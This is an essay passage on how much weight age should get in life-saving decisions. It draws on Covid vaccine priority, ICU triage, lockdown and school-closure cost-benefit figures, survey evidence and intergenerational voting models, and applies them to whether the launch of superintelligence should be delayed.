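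In *Science* in 2020, Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues proposed sharing vaccines between countries at first according to how many years of life each dose would save, rather than how many deaths it would prevent. Emanuel and Persad had earlier helped design the complete lives system, which favours adolescents and young adults. Within a country, though, counting years instead of deaths would hardly have changed which age groups came first for Covid vaccines. In the table above, an infection at 85 takes away almost four times as many years of life on average as one at 65, and 190 times as many as one at 25.

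Prioritarian weights would not have changed the oldest-first order much either. If the value of a life is measured by the logarithm of its length, an infection at 85 still counts about three times as much as one at 65. If only years of life lost are counted, an 85-year-old would have ranked below a typical 65-year-old only with less than about two years left to live, which may have been true of some care-home residents. A strict fair-innings rule that ignored deaths after 70 would have put people in their sixties first.

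So the vaccine order is weak evidence that governments value old lives as highly as young ones, because people could support it whether or not they held that view. But the committee's instructions give some indication of the aim. It normally follows NICE's cost-effectiveness methods, but for Covid ministers told it to ignore the cost of the vaccines, and it concentrated on preventing death and severe illness.

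CVF (2025), a campaign group for clinically vulnerable families, argued to the public inquiry that people living with vulnerable patients should have been vaccinated immediately after those patients, ahead of healthy age groups. The committee had given this priority only to people living with severely immunosuppressed patients. For the under-50s, the committee compared directly protecting people at higher risk, vaccinating to reduce transmission, and prioritising exposed occupations, according to a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It again chose to prioritise by age.

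One decision did make the old people who were first in line wait longer for full protection, which they had expected in three weeks. In December 2020, with cases rising fast, the committee advised delaying second doses for up to 12 weeks so that as many people as possible could have a first dose. Two later studies cited by Lim estimate that this prevented between 4,000 and 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021. The policy does well if each life saved counts equally, but it was controversial at the time, and the committee had to rely partly on experience with other vaccines.

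### Who got the intensive-care bed

When hospitals ran short of ventilators, saving one patient could mean refusing another, and the disagreement about age became public. On 6 March 2020, SIAARTI, the Italian society of anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors, advised its members that they might eventually have to set an age limit for admission to intensive care. It wanted to reserve beds for patients who were more likely to survive and, secondarily, for those who had more years to gain. It also rejected treating patients in order of arrival.

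Three weeks later the German Ethics Council took nearly the opposite position. It held that the constitution's protection of human dignity forbids the state to rank lives, so the state may not tell doctors to prefer patients who are younger or likely to live longer. Doctors who had to choose between patients could still follow medical criteria, and German intensive-care associations advised them to base the choice on each patient's chance of surviving the current illness.

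Suppose a 75-year-old has a 60% chance of surviving with the last ventilator and a 40-year-old has a 50% chance, and both will die without it. The German associations' rule favours the 75-year-old. If the survivors could expect 13 and 40 more years, the older patient would gain about 8 years on average and the younger one 20, so counting years favours the 40-year-old. The Italian advice gave grounds for choosing either patient and left much to the doctor, but it mostly followed the argument that the young have more to lose. The German position was closer to Harris's view that every life counts the same, although Harris would have drawn lots, while the associations went by the chance of survival.

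The Council also distinguished choosing between two new patients from disconnecting one patient to save another. It thought doctors could not be blamed in the first case, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but it considered the second unlawful even if the new patient had a much better chance. A technology launch that might kill healthy people resembles the second case more than the first, though the patient on the ventilator is a known person and nobody knows who would die in a launch. (In fact everybody would, in the delay case.)

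Public authorities mostly moved away from explicit age limits. Italy's national bioethics committee rejected age as a basis for choosing patients in April 2020, and in January 2021 SIAARTI helped issue new guidance that treated age as one part of a patient's overall condition. Dutch doctors' organisations proposed giving younger patients priority only when medical criteria did not settle the choice. They argued in part that older people had already lived more of their lives, but the government objected. In 2022 the German parliament banned the use of age in such decisions, but the constitutional court struck the law down in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

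Official rules cannot show how often doctors considered age anyway. A very old patient often has a poor chance of surviving weeks on a ventilator, so a rule based on survival can exclude many of the same people as an age limit would.

### Counting the benefits of lockdowns

Economists comparing the costs of lockdowns with the lives they might save had to put a value on preventing deaths, mostly among the old. In the American figures used in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020), about 81% of the people who had died of Covid by the end of May 2020 were 65 or over. Many economists valued each death prevented at about $10 million, the usual value of a statistical life.

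Three methods of valuing a Covid-19 death gave different averages. The first used the same value, $10.63 million, for every death. The second counted $455,484 for each year of life that a victim had probably lost, discounted at 3% a year, which lowered the average to $4.47 million. The third used evidence that workers' willingness to pay for safety peaks in middle age, and gave an average of $8.31 million. The reduction is larger for the very old. In an example in Conversable Economist's *Putting monetary values on health costs of coronavirus* (2021), adjusting for age lowers the value at 85 from $11 million to $3 million.

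In a widely cited 2020 estimate, Linda Thunström and colleagues at the University of Wyoming calculated that social distancing would save 1.24 million American lives and cost about $7.2 trillion in lost output. Valuing each life at $10 million, they found a net benefit of $5.2 trillion. To show how much the result depends on the value chosen, the table repeats the calculation with the three values, assuming that the people saved would have the same ages as the early victims.

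| Value per death avoided | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10.63 million, the same at every age | $13.2 trillion | +$6.0 trillion |
| $8.31 million, highest in middle age | $10.3 trillion | +$3.1 trillion |
| $4.47 million, based on years of life | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |

The policy's benefits far exceed its costs if every death prevented has the same value, but fall short if the value depends on the years of life saved. It breaks even at about $5.8 million per death prevented. Robinson later wrote in *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) that such differences are large enough to change the conclusions of well-known studies of distancing. Both methods are open to doubt. A fixed value per year is convenient, but Robinson and colleagues say that neither theory nor evidence supports it, and surveys give conflicting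 results on whether older people would pay less for safety than younger people.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked instead how much of one year's consumption society should give up to avoid all the deaths. Their answer was 41% if the virus would kill 0.81% of people and 28% if it would kill 0.44%. A short calculation gives similar results. Let *X* be the share of people who would die times the value per death, divided by yearly consumption per person, which was about $44,000 in the United States. If money loses its value to people at the rate γ = 2, the most that society should give up is

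share of consumption = *X* ÷ (1 + *X*)

At a death rate of 0.81%, the life-year value of $4.47 million gives *X* = 0.82 and a share of 45%, while the flat value of $10.63 million gives *X* = 1.96 and a share of 66%. At a death rate of 0.44%, the shares are 31% and 52%. Hall and colleagues' results are close to the life-year ones. Even the life-year method, which is less favourable to the old, implies that society should have been willing to bear a year of severe hardship to prevent every death. Real lockdowns prevented only some deaths, so these shares are upper limits on what a lockdown was worth.

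It is also unclear how much of the economic cost came from lockdowns. Using mobile-phone records, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by about 60% in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall. Most people stayed away by choice, to avoid the virus. Attributing the whole recession to government policy therefore overstates the policy's cost, and attributing all the lives saved to it overstates its benefit.

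Governments rarely published calculations of this kind, so it is hard to say which value they had in mind. They closed businesses to slow a disease that mostly killed people over 65, which fits the flat value better than the life-year value. But they also wanted to keep hospitals working for patients of every age, and in March 2020 nobody was sure how deadly the virus was.

### What pupils lost

School closures are the clearest example of a burden that fell on the young, who faced almost no risk from the virus. At their peak in April 2020, they affected about 1.5 billion pupils.

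A 2021 study by Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared Dutch primary pupils' test results before and after an eight-week school closure with the progress of earlier year groups. The pupils lost about a fifth of a school year's learning, roughly as much as the time the schools were shut, even though the Netherlands had good internet access. Losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education. In 2023 Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and put the average loss at about 35% of a school year. The loss appeared early in the pandemic and had barely shrunk by 2022. Most of the evidence came from richer countries, and pupils in poorer ones, where schools often stayed shut for longer, may have lost more.

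Sweden kept its primary schools open, and researchers there found no drop in young pupils' reading scores. This makes it more likely that school closures caused much of the learning loss elsewhere, though the pandemic also disrupted children's lives in other ways.

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann estimated in 2020 that losing a third of a school year would lower a pupil's lifetime income by about 3%. For a ten-year-old who would earn $50,000 a year from age 20 to 65, that is a loss of about $27,000, discounted at 3% a year. With the same discount rate and the life-year value above, preventing one infection in an 80-year-old was worth about $310,000, as much as the losses of about 11 such pupils. With the flat value it was worth $890,000, or the losses of about 33.

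On these figures, a closure affecting 330 pupils had to prevent about 10 to 30 infections among 80-year-olds to be worthwhile. This was plausible in March 2020, when few people were immune and there was no vaccine. It was much less plausible a year later in countries that had vaccinated most of their old people, or where the virus was spreading mainly outside schools. The calculation also adds up gains and losses across people, whereas a prioritarian would give extra weight to the poorer pupils, who lost most.

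Daniels's idea that people pass through every age offers some defence of the school closures. A child who loses schooling for the sake of the old could expect the same protection in a pandemic seventy years later. But pandemics are rare and don't always spare the young (the influenza of 1918 killed many people in their twenties and thirties). Children who lost part of their education in 2020 may never get a comparable benefit in return. Governments could have compensated them with more teaching, but Betthäuser's evidence suggests that most had not made up the loss by 2022.

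### What Covid cannot show about risks to everyone

These decisions suggest that societies will ask the young to give up income and schooling for the old but are reluctant to ask them to accept bodily harm. A risky launch would expose them to that kind of harm. Britain switched vaccines for people in their twenties because of a clot risk of 1.1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance of disaster is about 9,000 times as large. But the launch might also give the young centuries of life, whereas the vaccine offered healthy people in their twenties very little benefit.

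JCVI's principle against vaccinating children mainly to help adults applied only when those adults could be protected directly. In the delay case, only the launch would save the old, so the principle doesn't settle whether the young may be put at risk for them. Britain never had to answer that question because it had plenty of other vaccines.

The vaccine rules could also differ by age, and the authorities could correct them. Doctors gave one vaccine to people aged 60 and another to people aged 25, and the age limit moved twice in two months as reports of clots came in. By August 2021 the rate of clots was about 15 per million first doses. A trial with 10,000 vaccinated people would have had only about a 14% chance of including at least one case, so the danger became clear only after millions of people had taken the vaccine. Lim says that with hindsight the committee would have restricted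 the vaccine to older adults from the start. If a technology might kill everyone at once, the authorities could not protect one age group by giving it different rules, and nobody would be left to correct the rules after a first failure.

Decisions during Covid also gave very little weight to the unborn. The study of infection fatality rates found that the median national rate fell from 0.47% to 0.31% during 2020, so even an uncontrolled epidemic would have left nearly everyone alive and humanity's future intact. Officials could settle who got vaccinated first and how to triage patients without deciding whether people who may never exist have a claim. The cost-benefit studies don't resolve that question either, because a value per death leaves out everyone who might have lived later.

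## What people would accept, and who may decide for others

British officials could spare people in their twenties the risk of a blood clot from one vaccine by giving them another, but launching a technology that might kill everyone would expose all ages to the same risk. This raises the questions of whether people of different ages would accept the risk and who could accept it for those who would refuse or cannot answer.

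### Saving the young or the old

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys from the early 1990s that reached more than 3,000 American households. About 1,300 respondents answered the questions on age. Each chose between two medical programmes of equal cost, one for diseases that kill younger people (aged 20, 30 or 40, depending on the version of the question) and one for diseases that kill 60-year-olds. In the version with 20-year-olds, the programme for the young would save 200 people, and the number saved by the programme for 60-year-olds varied from 100 to 6,000.

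When the choice was between saving 200 people aged 20 and 600 people aged 60, 86% of respondents chose the 20-year-olds. The share fell to 56% when the older group numbered 1,000, and to 40% when it numbered 6,000. The typical respondent treated one 20-year-old as equal to about seven 60-year-olds. Counting only the years of life saved would give a ratio of about three to one, so most people gave the young more weight than the difference in remaining years alone supports.

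People did not simply favour the youngest, though. A 40-year-old counted for nearly as much as a 20-year-old, and Cropper and colleagues estimated that people most wanted to save 28-year-olds. That age is close to the peak in the old DALY weights, and the reason may be similar, since many people of about 30 are raising children.

Older respondents gave the same answers as younger ones, so self-interest among the young does not fully explain the preference for the young. If everyone over 65 counts a seventh as much as a younger person, the threshold that the formula derives from the American federal budget falls from 2.0 points to 0.40.

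The exact ratio is less reliable than the general preference. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes, and the answers changed abruptly between 600 and 1,000 people saved. The 40% who chose to save 200 young people over 6,000 older ones may have been refusing to trade one group against the other at any ratio.

The Moral Machine, a website set up by researchers at MIT, put a similar question to far more people. It showed visitors unavoidable self-driving car accidents and asked which outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) covers about 40 million of these decisions. According to MIT News, the three strongest preferences were for saving the young rather than the old, people rather than animals, and more people rather than fewer. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of "eastern" countries, including much of Asia. Quartz's *The East and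 West have very different ideas on who to save* reports a marked preference for saving children in the "western" group, which also included Kenya and South Africa.

The participants chose to visit the website, so they do not represent their countries. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) also argue that by forcing people to choose a victim, the website made them look as if they wanted cars to treat lives unequally. Their own studies, which used a different design, did not support the conclusion that people want this.

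In the driving experiment in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, participants had to hit one of two people on the road. About 90% saved a child over an adult, and about the same share saved a child over an elderly person, but only 72% saved an adult over an elderly person. Participants seem to have acted more on a special duty to children than on a count of remaining years, which would have made it easier to choose between a child and an elderly person than between a child and an adult.

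### How bad people think extinction would be

None of these questions involved the end of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied that in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the gap was bigger between the first two outcomes or the last two. Anyone who picks the last two thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because the last 20% of deaths also end humanity's future.

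| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors are certain to have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected. Many answers changed when fewer people died in the scenario or when people were reminded of the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude from this that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the long run.

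The plain version also gives a rough limit on how much people value the future. If the loss of everyone now alive counts as 1 and the loss of all later generations counts as *F*, the first gap is 0.8 and the second is 0.2 + *F*, so anyone who thinks the first is bigger must put *F* below 0.6. In the delay case, that puts their threshold between 0.47 and 0.76 percentage points. Most people who pictured a wonderful future thought the second gap was bigger, which puts their threshold below 0.47. Nobody in the study did this arithmetic, and many would probably reject it, but people clearly give the unborn much more weight once somebody mentions them.

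A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), also found that answers depended on how the question was asked. When Americans considered extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

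The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. For the typical Chinese respondent, the figures were 15% and 40%. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues got people to lower the chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but this did not make them rank extinction any higher against other issues. Such answers are a poor basis for calculating how much risk the public would accept, but better evidence that the wording of a referendum could decide its result.

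### Whether older people want faster AI

Out of narrow self-interest, the old should want superintelligence sooner than the young do. Consistent with this, Cropper and colleagues found that older people were less willing to wait when asked to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later. The typical respondent valued six lives saved in 25 years the same as one saved today. For lives saved within ten years, each extra decade of age raised the yearly discount rate by about one percentage point. A 70-year-old would therefore have needed about a fifth more lives than a 30-year-old to choose saving lives in five years over saving lives now.

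In surveys about AI itself, however, older Americans are more worried than younger ones. In an August 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 61% of Americans aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 4% were more excited. Among people aged 18 to 29, 42% were more concerned and 17% more excited. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development, and 9% wanted speed first. Even if everyone in that 9% had been over 65, fewer than half of people over 65 would have wanted speed first.

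These polls were about AI in general and none offered a cure for ageing, so they are weak evidence of what an 80-year-old would say to Bostrom's operation. They do suggest that old people are not currently asking for rapid AI development.

Bostrom expects stated preferences to differ from narrow interests. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be after it arrives. They may care about grandchildren or future generations, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Any of these could explain the polls. An old person who associates AI with fraud and fake videos has little reason to want more of it, and one who expects cures to take fifteen years has little to gain from them. Both might change their minds if working treatments appeared.

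### Consent

Haggstrom argues that the people at risk should decide, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He does not ask for everyone's consent, because somebody would always refuse and the demand would amount to a ban. He objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

Haggstrom also doubts that people would consent. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects an answer below 1%. This is a guess, and the answer might change if the person were seriously ill. But overruling it on the ground that people do not understand their own interests would be strongly paternalistic, and Haggstrom rejects such paternalism at the level of risk that some of Bostrom's tables allow.

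A commenter on Bostrom's paper made a related complaint, that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but that someone can still work out the risks and benefits to help them choose. Likewise, he said, one can study how a launch date would affect various interests "independently of who (or what institution)" ought to decide. He added that the real outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge them.

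The distinction is a sound defence of the paper, since a doctor can estimate the odds of an operation without performing it. But the comparison with surgery still fails, because a heart patient accepts a risk only to their own body, and other patients with the same disease remain free to refuse. A launch would impose its risk on 8.2 billion people, including those who refused.

The old can also appeal to consent, because a rule that postpones the launch binds people who never agreed to it. A dying person who would accept a 10% risk for a cure cannot do so without exposing others to it. Most people would still expect more justification from those who introduce a new danger than from those who leave things as they are. That seems reasonable, but it is a moral assumption that favours the young, and it gets weaker as the danger falls and more people die during the wait.

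Parents normally consent to a treatment for their child when it is good for that child. In the delay case, waiting a year to lower the risk from 10% to 9% improves the child's chance of surviving, so a parent thinking only of the child would have to refuse an immediate launch. Nobody can consent for the unborn in this way, because no particular person exists yet to represent.

### What a majority would choose

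Majority consent would probably mean a longer wait than the head count does. A vote counts how many people gain from waiting, not how much each of them gains or loses, and deaths are concentrated among a small minority. Bostrom puts the world's median age at a little over 30. Suppose that, worldwide, a typical person of about that age has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in a year, and a typical adult, who is somewhat older, has roughly a 0.3% chance. Suppose too that everyone votes for whatever gives them the best chance of surviving the launch.

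| Who decides | Fall in a 10% risk that justifies waiting a year | Total wait if the risk falls by a tenth each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head count of everyone alive | 0.69 points | Just under 4 years |
| Majority of adults | 0.27 points | 12 years |
| Majority, with parents voting for their children | 0.18 points | 16 years |

About a billion people would die in 16 years at today's rate. Most would be old, and they would be outvoted every year. A voter who also cared about an ageing parent would choose a shorter wait. Requiring more than a bare majority to approve the launch, as Haggstrom's "solid majority" suggests, would lengthen the wait.

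This is a democratic version of a problem Bostrom noticed, which is that decision-makers who are never very old or very ill may postpone a launch forever. Bostrom thinks competition between several developers would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. However, competition can also prevent a justified delay.

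In the calculation above, the majority stops waiting when the risk has fallen to about 2%, so voting does not cause an endless delay as long as safety work keeps making progress. If the work stalled while the risk was still higher, waiting would no longer help anyone, and self-interested voters would launch at once.

### A game between generations

The economist Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, studies what happens when each generation decides for itself. In this model, an endless line of generations each live for two periods, one young and one old, so two generations are always alive together. The young choose whether to use a risky technology:

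- Using it gives the young a benefit *s*, and the old get nothing.
- The technology may be safe or dangerous. Everyone shares the same belief about this, and *p* is the chance that it is dangerous.
- If it is dangerous, each use has a chance *λ* of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe costs everyone alive 1 unit, whether young or old, and is over by the next period.
- After a catastrophe, everyone knows the truth and stops. After a use without one, people become more confident and *p* falls.

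Suppose *s* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.5. Young people who think only about the present will use the technology if their benefit, *s*, exceeds their expected loss, *p* × *λ*, which happens when *p* is below 20%. The old face the same expected loss and get no benefit, so the benefit exceeds the two generations' combined expected loss only if *p* is below 10%.

The young also know that they will be old when the next generation chooses whether to use the technology. If the next generation will use it whatever happens, the young have less reason to hold back. But if using it safely would encourage the next generation to try it too, the young have a reason not to use it.

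An equilibrium is a rule that no generation can gain by breaking while the others follow it. Pitsuwan proves that the equilibria in this game (of the kind in which every generation follows the same rule) all take the form "use the technology if *p* is below some cutoff", and that a whole range of cutoffs will work. The cutoffs can be compared with the choice of a planner who adds up the welfare of all generations. The results depend on *δ*, which measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. With *s* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.5, they are:

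| *δ* | Cutoffs the generations may settle on | Planner's cutoff | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16% to 27% | 14% | Always too much risk |
| 0.7 | 15% to 31% | 19% | May be right |
| 0.9 | 14% to 36% | 38% | Always too little risk |

When the future counts for little, selfish generations choose badly mainly because the young ignore the harm to the old. When it counts for a lot, the planner is willing to take early risks because later generations will benefit from knowing whether the technology is safe, but selfish generations will not take risks for the sake of later ones. Their choices can match the planner's only between these extremes, and even then they may settle on the wrong cutoff.

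In the model, giving the old an equal say overcorrects the first problem, and every equilibrium then has too little use of the technology. The best division gives the young more than half of the power but not all of it. With *δ* at 0.5, giving the young about 71% of the power makes the planner's choice one of the equilibria. No division helps when the future counts for a lot, because the old never want the technology.

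These results apply to the delay case only with major changes. Pitsuwan considers technologies whose profits go to people in mid-career, while the old mainly want to avoid disasters. The old stand to gain most from a cure for ageing, so the argument for giving the young more power does not apply there. The value of learning also disappears if the first catastrophe kills everyone. Later generations always exist in the model, so it does not cover the loss of people who are never born.

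The version with permanent damage is closer to the case of extinction. In this version, a generation that causes a catastrophe also suffers from it in old age, which makes it more careful. But with *δ* at 0.7, the generations' cutoffs still run from about 10% to 15%, while the planner's is about 6%, so the generations take too much risk in this example.

### Votes and offices for people who cannot vote

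One way to give children more power is to let parents vote for them, as in Vanhuysse's proposal of half an extra vote for each child. In a country where 22% of people are children and 18% are 65 or over, the old have 23% of the votes. If each child's two parents each got an extra half vote, the share held by the old would fall to 18%. The real change could be smaller or larger, since turnout differs by age.

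Proposals to give children a vote that their parents would cast came before the German parliament in 2003 and 2008, but neither became law. No elections have been held under such a system, so claims about its effects are mostly predictions. Parents might use the extra votes for their own interests, and many would favour an earlier launch for the sake of their own parents. The unborn would benefit only as far as their interests match those of living children. Those interests match on the danger of extinction, but less well on public debt or nuclear waste, which today's children might prefer to pass on.

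A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An independent Future Generations Commissioner advises them, reviews their work and makes recommendations, but cannot block a decision. The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. But the first minister, Mark Drakeford, also gave the cost as a reason, so it is hard to say how much difference the office made. Such offices can also lose their independence. Hungary created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy of its general ombudsman in 2012.

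Better evidence comes from *Cooperating with the future*, a laboratory experiment by Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2014. Groups of volunteers shared a stock of resources, and a later group got a full stock only if the earlier one had not taken too much. When each person decided alone, a greedy minority almost always used up the stock. When the group voted on how much everyone could take, the stock usually lasted. Most people were willing to leave something for strangers who came later but needed a way to restrain the rest.

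A developer racing its rivals is like the volunteers who decided alone, because its restraint achieves little if the others continue. But the volunteers gave up only a little money. With delay, the old would lose their lives, so the majority would be restraining people who have much more at stake.

### The cost of delay in the pacing proposals

By late 2026, the leaders of some AI companies were asking for rules of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a full stop partly because of AI's benefits, so he does take account of what patients would lose. Their loss is a reason to keep any delay short, but it does not settle how much extra weight to give people who will die during the delay.

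Judging roughly from the delay case, if a 60- to 90-day wait postponed the launch by as long, about 10 to 15 million people would die in the meantime. On a head count, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.12 to 0.19 percentage points. To accept the wait, an 80-year-old facing a 10% risk would want a reduction of 0.7 to 1.05 points, while a ten-year-old would want only about 0.002 points. Several such waits in a row could add up to the full year of the delay case.

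A pause by one company may delay the launch by much less time than the pause lasts. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A delay that short would mean 340,000 to 510,000 deaths in the delay case, compared with about 7 million for six weeks. Counting only lives, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.005 percentage points.
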